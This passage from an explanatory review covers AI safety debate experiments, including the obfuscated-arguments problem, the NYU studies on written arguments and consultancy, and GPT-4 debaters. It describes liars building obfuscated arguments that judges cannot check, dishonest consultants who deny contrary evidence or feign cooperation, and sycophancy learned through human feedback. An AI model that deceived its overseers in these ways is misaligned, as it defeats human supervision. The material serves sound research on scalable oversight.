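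Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack. Researchers can save a copy of an AI model, but human debaters had to imitate this by replaying the debate from an earlier point.

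The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their write-up reports no accuracy figures. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work, in which people tried to win by any strategy they could find and the researchers changed the rules in response.

### Obfuscated arguments

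The new rules left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which a few steps are false but neither debater can find them. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. The judge cannot reject the argument on that basis, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long, sound argument.

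Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a liar can build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar can split each of them again in the same way, giving four claims, only one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. The debate follows a single branch, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split will reach the false claim about once in 1,024 debates.

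As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They found no remedy, and concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold up despite a few.

In the pixel game, the honest player can look at any disputed spot. A debater with a story's text can also look up a disputed passage, and Michael and colleagues saw no obfuscated arguments in their story debates. But a physicist may be sure that a conclusion is wrong and have nowhere to look up which step failed.

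## Did written arguments help people who could only skim the story?

Before anyone tested written arguments about a text, Perez and colleagues tested how much well-chosen quotes alone could influence readers' answers. The short passages came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentence most likely to make a question-answering model choose that answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered the question after reading only that sentence. On RACE, which has four options per question, workers chose the right answer 52.5% of the time with no sentence at all, and 74.6% of the time with a sentence that the best program had picked for the right answer. A sentence picked for a wrong answer raised the share of workers choosing it from 15.8% to 31.1%, so the programs could also mislead people, though less often. In a second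 test, competing programs picked sentences for all the answers, and workers read the combined selection, about a fifth of the passage. With the best programs, they answered 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for workers who read the full passage. Workers did just as well (73.5%) with sentences that people had picked without favouring any answer, so competition between the programs had no visible benefit on RACE. Each test used only 100 questions per exam set.

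Written arguments did not make judges more accurate in either of two experiments that Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022. The first gave judges one argument for each answer, and the second added counter-arguments. In both, judges could open the story for a limited time, and their accuracy was compared with that of judges who had the story but no arguments. Arguments ought to help more than quotes alone, because a writer can explain what a quote implies and why it settles the question. Neither experiment included a consultancy condition.

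### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, published in April 2022, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers through the freelancing website Upwork and took texts and questions from a draft of QuALITY. They counted a wrong answer as tempting enough to use if at least three of the five hurried readers who had checked the question for Pang and colleagues had chosen it, or if most of the unhurried readers had named it the best distractor.

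Each writer read the whole story and argued for one answer to each question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct, though someone who has just read the story will usually know. They earned $18 per story, plus a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. With bonuses, the writers averaged about $21 an hour. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers, on 112 texts.

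One question is about what shows the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he does not realise people in the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar, will think of him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the correct answer quotes Si's confusion when a woman at the bar notices his space pin, and argues that he is as star-struck by her as she is by him. The other writer quotes a line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch, and argues that he cares little for prestige and wants only enough money to live on. This makes Si sound humble, but the writer never mentions how he behaved at the banquet. An opponent could have pointed out this gap, but the two writers worked independently.

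The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a 90-second timer, which opened the whole story along with any snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. When the time ran out, all of this disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. Failing to choose counted as a wrong answer.

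Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, a split meant to discourage guessing. A judge who was right 65% of the time could make about $16 an hour. Roughly one question in ten was an attention check, such as a question whose wrong answer came with snippets and an argument about something else. The typical judge got 89% of these right, so most judges were trying.

Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story alone, the story with both writers' snippets, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges moved between conditions during the study but never answered the same question in more than one.

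### Snippets helped, arguments did not

Judges did best with the story and snippets and worst with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues show the overall results only in a chart without numbers, but an appendix lists accuracy for three sets of questions, grouped by who had found the wrong answer tempting.

| The wrong answer had tempted | Story | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
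|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong to the first group. Overall accuracy must therefore have been between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with snippets, and 70% or 71% with both snippets and arguments. The snippets raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 or 3. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for that drop and conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

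Across the rows, judges with 90 seconds did worst on wrong answers that had tempted only people who read the whole story. This is odd, because wrong answers that had fooled other hurried readers should have given them the most trouble. Parrish and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

By the standards of the pixel game, in which players only reveal evidence, this experiment was a modest success for debate. Judges did better when rival players chose evidence for them, but the writers' commentary on that evidence did not help. The experiment cannot show that the rivalry mattered, because Parrish and colleagues had no condition in which a neutral person picked the snippets. Perez and colleagues did test neutral selection, and it did as well as their competing programs on RACE.

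### How judges used the arguments

Many judges may have hardly read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with the story and snippets, and 57 seconds when there were arguments too. Two arguments of the maximum length come to about 170 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read. Judges who spent only three more seconds must have skimmed the arguments or read them in place of something else. Most submitted an answer before the 90 seconds were up. The pay may have encouraged them to hurry, because a faster judge could answer more questions in an hour.

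Parrish and colleagues had also tried other time limits in a pilot with a separate group of 55 judges, with five judges per question. The limit was 60 seconds at first, but several judges complained that this was too short to read the arguments. The researchers then allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round and 120 seconds for half of them in the third. Accuracy barely changed, and was slightly lower with 120 seconds than with 90. The longer limits helped most when judges had only the story, which suggests that the arguments did not fail for lack of reading time. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may be too short, in which case judges would have rushed under every limit.

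Some judges ignored the arguments on purpose. Of the 91 who completed a paid survey afterwards, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading, and the remaining 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Parrish and colleagues call mistrust a logical response when half the arguments are false, but they had not intended judges to stop reading them. The mistrustful judges were as accurate as the others. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference. These habits were self-reported, and careful people may be more likely to read snippets.

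The arguments did influence judges, partly through their length. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favouring the longer argument did not make judges more accurate. Each additional snippet supporting an answer made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose it when they also had arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they did not.

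### How the researchers read the first result

Parrish and colleagues call the single-turn study limited in scope and do not consider it strong evidence against debate in general. They suggest that the arguments may have misled some judges because neither writer could respond to the other. The original proposal's central claim is about refuting lies, but judges in this study never saw a refutation.

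Samuel Bowman's group at New York University ran both studies. In the forum post *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explains that the group wanted a way to get reliable answers about a story without anyone spending the 20 minutes or so needed to read it. The group used skilled human writers because the language models of the time handled long texts poorly, and a failure with skilled writers would be better evidence about the method than a failure with a weak model. Bowman took the result as only a "very slight update" towards thinking debate is difficult to use in practice. He thought a debate with one turn needs an extremely careful judge, which the time limit ruled out, while several turns might be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the discussion.

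Two researchers who had worked on OpenAI's physics debates replied to Bowman. Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, though they might need to be quite complicated. He wrote that if longer debates could not, it would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about a short story herself, was more doubtful that they would work robustly. Her debaters often inferred something from a passage's style and word choice but could not point to the words responsible. Evidence could also be spread over many weak quotes. The honest debater then had to persuade the judge that ten weak quotes added up to a strong case and did not just repeat the same hint. However, Barnes guessed that the single-turn study had failed simply because its debates were too shallow.

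### Adding counter-arguments

For the two-turn study, published in October 2022, Parrish and colleagues took questions and arguments from the first study and hired writers to rebut the arguments. The paper's main text says there were ten writers, but its appendix says twelve. For each question, a writer saw both arguments and rebutted one, adding snippets if they wished. For each judge who chose the answer the writer had supported, the writer earned a bonus of 20 cents if that answer was correct and 75 cents if it was wrong.

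In the example about the alien ship's main concern, the writer defending the wrong answer claims that the ship's masters set a trap for the passengers and are probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove this, but a judge with the story open can check it. That judge could also have looked for bounty hunters without reading the counter-argument.

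Parrish and colleagues recruited judges more selectively this time, hiring 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, whose applications included a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. After a pilot, they kept the 16 judges who had been most accurate once they could see the story. They also used the pilot to set a new time limit of five minutes per judgment, which was long enough for most of these judges to read the arguments and consult the text.

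Each judge answered a question twice, first after reading the opening arguments and their snippets, then after reading the counter-arguments and any further snippets. They had access to the story both times. In the comparison condition, judges saw the snippets in the same two steps but without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues left out the story-only condition because the first study had already shown that snippets helped.

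Judges answered on a seven-point scale. The middle point meant abstaining, and the three points on either side expressed increasing confidence in the answer on that side. The experimenters let judges abstain because in some real decisions a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, and a supervisor who knows when to abstain may be useful even if debate does not raise accuracy.

### Paying judges to abstain

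The bonuses were supposed to make judges report their confidence honestly. Under the first scheme, called "simple", a judge with full confidence gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong. Abstaining earned 15 cents. If *p* is the chance that the judge is right, the expected bonus for full confidence, in cents, is

$$60p - 60(1-p) = 120p - 60$$

The expected bonus from full confidence is more than the 15 cents for abstaining only when *p* is above 62.5%. A judge who is 60% sure expects 12 cents from full confidence, so abstaining is better. At 70%, the expected bonus is 24 cents. The intermediate settings had smaller gains and losses. Parrish and colleagues chose the amounts so that judges would do best by abstaining when less than about 60% sure and expressing full confidence when at least 70% sure.

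Judges were more confident than the experimenters expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues then introduced a second payment scheme that encouraged abstaining. Full confidence earned 45 cents if right and cost 55 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 20 cents, so full confidence paid more on average only if a judge had a more than 75% chance of being right. The experimenters also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

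The table gives the results. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out abstentions.

| Bonus scheme | Judges had story and | Judgment | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Snippets | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple | Snippets | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
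| Simple | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Encouraged to abstain | Snippets | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Encouraged to abstain | Snippets | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Encouraged to abstain | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Encouraged to abstain | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

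Under the simple scheme, judges without arguments were correct 74.8% of the time at both steps. Judges with arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. They were also confident and wrong more often, and confident and right less often, than judges without arguments.

The gap almost vanished when judges had a stronger reason to abstain. Judges with arguments abstained more often than judges without them, but were right about as often when they answered. The share of correct answers among judges with arguments rose by about four points between the first judgment and the second. The counter-arguments probably contributed little to this gain, because judges without any arguments improved by more than three points over the same two steps.

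To test these differences, Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions. The three factors were whether judges had arguments, whether the judgment was the first or the second, and which bonus scheme applied. With abstentions removed, no factor or combination of factors significantly affected how often judges were right. On the full seven-point scale, only the bonus scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). Judging from the 12 in F(1,12), the analysis used data from 13 judges, so few that it could easily miss a real difference of three points in either direction.

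Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake, since the loss appeared only under the simple scheme. The evidence for this is weak, because neither the loss nor the interaction between arguments and bonuses was statistically significant. The judges also worked under the simple scheme first, so they had more practice and feedback by the time the experimenters changed the bonuses.

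### Were the arguments good enough?

Poor writing could have produced the same result, so members of the research team read four of the stories and rated the arguments about them. Two people scored each argument from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one for that answer. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The raters also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to rebut. The writers therefore seem to have argued well, although the raters had designed the task and knew which answers were correct.

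In the same reading, the raters found two kinds of question. In the first, one answer is plainly true and the other false. The raters thought dishonest writers were at a strong disadvantage here, because they had to lie or take facts out of context while honest writers could point to facts in the text. The second kind asks for interpretation, such as of a story's mood, and was more evenly balanced. Both answers may be defensible, with one slightly better or more complete, and some raters felt that these questions were open to real debate. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. They do not report accuracy separately for the two kinds, so it is unclear whether arguments helped judges on the factual questions.

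Counter-arguments could also improve results on only a fairly small share of questions, because judges in the comparison condition, who had five minutes, the story and the snippets, were already right on about 81% of the questions they decided. Even the majority vote of unhurried readers matched QuALITY's answer key on only 93.5% of all questions, though those readers chose among four options instead of two.

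Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions and may be harmful when judges have little reason to abstain. They leave open that it could help elsewhere, for instance on highly technical tasks. In a later comment under his post, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or in a setting that limited time and discussion so strictly.

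## How was debate tested with judges who could not read the story?

In the next experiment from Bowman's group, published by Michael and colleagues in November 2023, judges could no longer read the story, only the passages that debaters quoted. The group also removed the limits on time and discussion, so judges could question the debaters, who had to keep defending their claims until the judge chose to stop. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the debates between people, compared with 74% of the sessions in which they questioned a single human expert.

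The design is a form of "sandwiching", a test that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters give non-experts a question that experts can answer, and see whether a method of supervision brings the non-experts up to the experts' level. Here the judges are the non-experts, and the debaters, who have read the story, are the experts.

### Choosing the questions

Michael and colleagues used only the Project Gutenberg stories in QuALITY, which average 27,700 characters. They kept the questions from the hard subset that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They dropped questions that these readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because a debater might settle them with a single quote. They used the option that these readers had most often named as the best distractor as the wrong answer.

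The last two choices relied on rough ratings. Pang and colleagues measured the readers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median was 0.12 for how much context a question needed and 0.21 for which wrong answer was the best distractor. The selected questions therefore probably included some that a single quote could settle.

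### The participants

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, so they knew what result the researchers hoped to find. Three of those six had also debated competitively. The last participant was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

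In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman says that law students would also have suited the task, but that the debate team was easy to hire and excited about the work. The debaters came in for several hours a week over several months. The university paid them by the hour regardless of their results, so the only rewards for winning were what Bowman calls "cookies and praise" and a place on one of three leaderboards, which ranked participants by their average score as judge, honest debater and dishonest debater.

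Usually two or three participants read each story, and the others each judged a question about it. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have given away part of the plot. Participants could take their turns online at any time, but the researchers also scheduled weekly sessions to keep the debates moving. The software hid participants' names until the debate was over and they had filled in a feedback form.

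After each debate, everyone learned the correct answer. The group also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues gave this much feedback because they wanted to know how well debate works once people are good at it, and they had time to collect only a limited number of debates.

### A debate from start to finish

1. The software randomly assigns the two answers to debaters A and B. The judge reads the question and both answers, gives a probability for each, and can add a comment.
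2. Both debaters write an opening speech without seeing the other's.
3. The judge reads the two speeches, states new probabilities, and either ends the debate or continues it, usually with questions for one or both debaters.
4. If the debate continues, A replies first and then B, who can respond to what A has just written.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate. The last probabilities are the judge's verdict.

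Each speech can contain up to 750 characters, or roughly 125 words. Up to 250 of those characters can be certified quotes, which the software highlights in yellow and lists beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story. Debaters can type other lines from the story as ordinary text, but the judge cannot check them. If both debaters use their full quote allowance, one round reveals about 1.8% of an average story.

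The judge saw neither speech until both debaters had finished. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the delay could have revealed who was lying.

One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues picked at random for publication is about a story called "Cosmic Yo-Yo". The question was what gave a woman named Starre the right to claim an asteroid when two spacemen arrived to collect it. Answer A was that common law gives asteroids up to a certain size to whoever is on them, and answer B was that her grandfather had bought it for her. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

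Debater A opened with a quote in which Starre states the rule almost word for word. Debater B claimed that the grandfather had bought the asteroid and that its size was irrelevant. The judge moved to 85% for A and asked B to respond to the quote. B replied that Starre was lying to escape a forced marriage. The judge, now at 91%, asked B for evidence of the lie and of the purchase. B quoted a line about rich men holding weddings on asteroids, but nothing about a purchase, and the judge ended the debate at 99% for A, whose answer was correct. One quote had almost decided the debate, even though the researchers had tried to exclude questions that a single quote could settle.

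The judge's task is to work out which answer the question's writer marked as correct. In a debate about the specialities of two doctors, one debater told the judge that both answers were wrong and then argued about which one the writer probably had in mind. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges should have to rule against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread a story and judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. Judges usually ruled against a debater who told an obvious lie anyway.

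### What the pilots changed

The researchers began testing the rules in the autumn of 2022, first among themselves and then with members of the debate team. In one early version, the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether the judge thought they had refuted a point, and their opponents could bait them into arguing about it again. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic that nobody thought to explain. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too early, because people who know a story find it hard to imagine how their case looks to someone who doesn't. A quiet judge had caused similar problems in the informal debate about complexity classes that Irving and Askell described. Michael and colleagues therefore had the judge speak in every round and decide when to end the debate.

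The debaters give their opening speeches simultaneously because a debater who spoke first could frame the whole debate, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could build a story around what the honest one had said. Later speeches are sequential because this makes the argument easier to follow.

The researchers also tried other length limits. Debaters did not always use all the space that longer limits allowed, and shorter limits sometimes left too little room for a complete argument.

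### Scoring the judge

The limit on quotes applies to each round, so a judge who never stopped could still read the whole story in about 55 rounds. The judge's score therefore includes a small penalty for each extra round:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who declares both answers equally likely at the start scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. After 55 extra rounds, even a judge who was certain of the correct answer would score −2.75.

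In the asteroid debate, the judge continued twice after the opening speeches and finished at 99% for the correct answer. Counting those two continuations, the score is

$$\log_2 0.99 - 0.05 \times 2 \approx -0.01 - 0.10 = -0.11$$

The scoring rule penalizes a confident mistake far more than a long debate. If A had been wrong, the judge would have given the correct answer a probability of only 1%, and the score would have been log₂ 0.01 − 0.10, or about −6.74.

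The logarithm also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that A is correct. If the judge reports 70%, the expected score before the penalty is about −0.88. If the judge exaggerates and reports 90%, it falls to −1.10. In general, a judge who believes *q* but reports *r* loses this much on average:

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so judges do best by reporting what they believe. Only the final report counts towards the score. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misstate their earlier probabilities either, though a judge could have understated them to make a debater work harder.

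The size of the penalty determines when another round is worth having. Before the penalty, a calibrated judge with confidence *p* in one answer can expect to score

$$p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expected score is −0.469 at 90% confidence and −0.402 at 92%. The difference is about 0.067, just more than the 0.05 penalty for a round. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with this case in mind, so that a judge who was already fairly sure would still have a reason to continue. An undecided judge needs a bigger change in confidence, because the expected score rises slowly near 50%. A judge who starts at 50% must reach about 63% to offset the penalty for one round, so moving to 60% is not enough.

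Judges cannot know beforehand which way the next speeches will move them. Another round is worth its scoring penalty if the judge expects to learn more than 0.05 bits from it on average, where one bit is the information needed to settle an even choice between two answers. Judges often stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged them from continuing, which the score did not take into account.

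A debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The score includes no penalty for longer debates, because a penalty would have given debaters a reason to argue badly and lose quickly when they expected to lose.

### Consultancy

Judges might do just as well by questioning one person who had read the story, so high accuracy in these debates would not show that the second debater had helped. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test this.

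In consultancy, the question, the two answers and the judge's score work as in a debate, but the judge talks with only one expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge and the consultant take turns until the judge decides to stop. The consultant can write 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 characters of certified quotes. These limits are twice a debater's, so each round allows as much argument and evidence as a round of debate.

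Consultants try to convince the judge of their assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong. But Bowman points out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that if they refuse to answer awkward questions, a judge who notices may rule against them.

Michael and colleagues illustrated the method with a consultancy about "The Cool War", a spy story. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge asked what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant replied that the police had caught the Cubans with weapons, but did not mention that Pashkov had planted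 an invoice to incriminate them.

The judge then demanded only certified quotes and spent two turns asking for the first and last 500 characters of the story. After eleven speeches from the consultant, the judge gave up and assigned 60% to the wrong answer. The judge's doubts limited the penalty for the mistake to 1.32 points (log₂ 0.4 = −1.32), but the ten extra rounds took off another 0.50. The total of −1.82 was worse than the −1 for assigning 50% to each answer.

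In their regular meetings, participants worked out tactics for both sides of a consultancy. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quote, or to describe how the other answer might be true and have the consultant disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned to deny that any contrary evidence existed, or to pretend to cooperate when the judge became suspicious. These tactics made consultancy a more demanding comparison than one prepared argument from each expert would have been.

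### Consultancy as a worst case of human feedback

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge has to assess the claims of a single unreliable expert. Ordinary training can accidentally teach a model to mislead people, for example through sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Michael and colleagues expect such behaviour to become more common and harder to detect as models become more knowledgeable and better at arguing. Experimenters produce this behaviour on purpose by assigning the consultant a wrong answer, so that they can measure how well judges cope with it.

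Michael and colleagues gave consultants a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer so that judges would start from even odds in both debate and consultancy. If consultants had been right 90% of the time, judges could have reached 90% accuracy by always believing them. The 50% figure is not an estimate of how often real models mislead people, and a model trained on human feedback may be right far more often.

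*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where one person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the 2023 study was the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate. Carro and colleagues still used consultancy in 2026 to simulate training with human feedback. Other researchers have objected to it or changed it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, describes a version called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

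### The four conditions

The experiment compared debate with consultancy twice, once with human experts arguing and once with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The judges were human in both comparisons.

| Condition | Expert | Limit per speech (quotes) | Start | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | Two people | 750 characters (250) | February 2023 | 154 |
| Human consultancy | One person | 1,500 characters (500) | June 2023 | 96 |
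| AI debate | GPT-4 on both sides | 750 characters (250) | July 2023 | 87 |
| AI consultancy | GPT-4 | 1,500 characters (500) | July 2023 | 76 |

Michael and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to debate rather than training it to. The long prompt contained the rules, two other stories with sample transcripts, the full text of the story in question and the session so far. It told GPT-4 to persuade the judge, support its claims with quotes, avoid repeating them and never concede. It did not matter if GPT-4 had seen the stories in training, because debaters are supposed to know them.

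Anyone repeating the experiment can use the researchers' published software and prompts, and the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released through New York University's archive. The printed prompts need care because they give the quote limit both as a placeholder for a number of words and as a fixed 250 words. The researchers filled the placeholder by dividing the character limit by five, and the fixed limit is far more than a debater could use. The original study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

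The researchers introduced the four conditions in stages. Data collection lasted from February to August 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June and added the AI debaters to their software in July. Some participants joined or left during those months. By the time regular feedback meetings began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants and GPT-4.

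## Did debate beat consultancy, and why did judges still err?

When people did the arguing, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference Michael and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about equally accurate in both formats. Most mistakes in human debates involved a judge who missed an argument or stopped too soon, or an honest debater who overlooked useful evidence.

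| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| All characters per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| Information gained per round (bits) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
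| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error of final judgments | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The character counts for debates combine both debaters.

Even a judge who had read the story would not score 100%, because some of the answers marked as correct in QuALITY are doubtful. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling on accuracy from feedback forms, on which debaters rated from 1 to 5 whether the marked answer was correct. Debaters chose the middle rating, meaning that either answer was equally defensible, 10% of the time, and one of the two lowest ratings 3% of the time. Counting each middle rating as half a mistake and each low rating as a whole one puts the ceiling at about 92.5% (the rounded figures give 92%). Judges' accuracy in human debate was within 8.5 points of that ceiling.

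The true ceiling is probably higher than 92.5%, because the judge only has to work out which answer the question's writer marked. In the debate about the two doctors' specialities, neither answer was right, but the judge still chose the marked one. A ceiling of 92.5% would also imply about 12 unavoidable mistakes in 154 debates, but Michael and colleagues blamed a faulty question for only three. The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 human debates, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

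### Better answers from less evidence

Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for human consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, based on the number of rounds. Debates were only about 11% shorter in characters of argument and quotation (roughly 3,600 against 4,000), because debaters used more of their allowance in each round. They contained about 39% less quoted evidence.

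Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, although they saw less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote heavily because the judge has no other reason to trust them. In a debate, as in the image game, a claim becomes more credible if a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

The sessions about "The Cool War" illustrate the difference. The consultant quoted a line in which Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice but never revealed that Pashkov later planted it to incriminate them, and the judge chose the wrong answer. In a human debate on the same question, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer after the opening speeches. When the judge asked how anyone had framed the Cubans, the honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater did not contest it, and the judge ended the debate after three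 rounds with 99% on the correct answer. Michael and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often an opponent keeps the judge from making a mistake.

They find it encouraging that judges needed so little of the text, because nobody could read all the material behind a hard scientific question. But some debates were short because a single quote almost settled them, as in the one about Starre's asteroid. Debates might need far more evidence when the answer depends on many scattered details.

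### Scores below a coin flip

Judges of human debates averaged a score of −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 they would have received for immediately declaring both answers equally likely. Judges in the other three conditions averaged below −1, so they would have scored higher on average by doing that.

These low scores seem hard to reconcile with accuracies of 74% to 80%. Michael and colleagues attribute them to the penalty for extra rounds. The penalty does matter, because each round subtracted 0.05 points and conveyed 0.01 bits or less in those three conditions, against 0.09 bits in human debate. But four rounds subtracted at most 0.20 points, and without any penalty human consultancy would still have averaged about −1.04, below the score for a coin flip.

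The rest of the loss comes from confident mistakes. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time, as in human debate, but reports 99% confidence every time. The average score before the penalty is

$$0.84\log_2 0.99 + 0.16\log_2 0.01 \approx -1.08$$

This judge scores worse than a coin flip despite being right on five out of six questions. Reporting 84% confidence every time would raise the average score to −0.63. In human consultancy, a judge with 74% accuracy who always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty.

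Michael and colleagues measure this problem with expected calibration error. They group judgments by stated confidence into bands of ten percentage points and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each band. A perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of 0. Final judgments had an error of 0.11, or 11 percentage points, in human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other conditions.

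In every condition, judges who reported at least 90% confidence were overconfident. In human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, so they were wrong more than twice as often as their confidence implied. At lower confidence levels, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Calibration matters because Michael and colleagues want debate to fail safely. If a debate is too confusing to resolve, a supervisor who reports 50% confidence loses some time but does not endorse a falsehood. Judges could not yet do this reliably, and they made some of their mistakes at 99% confidence.

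### Honest and dishonest consultants

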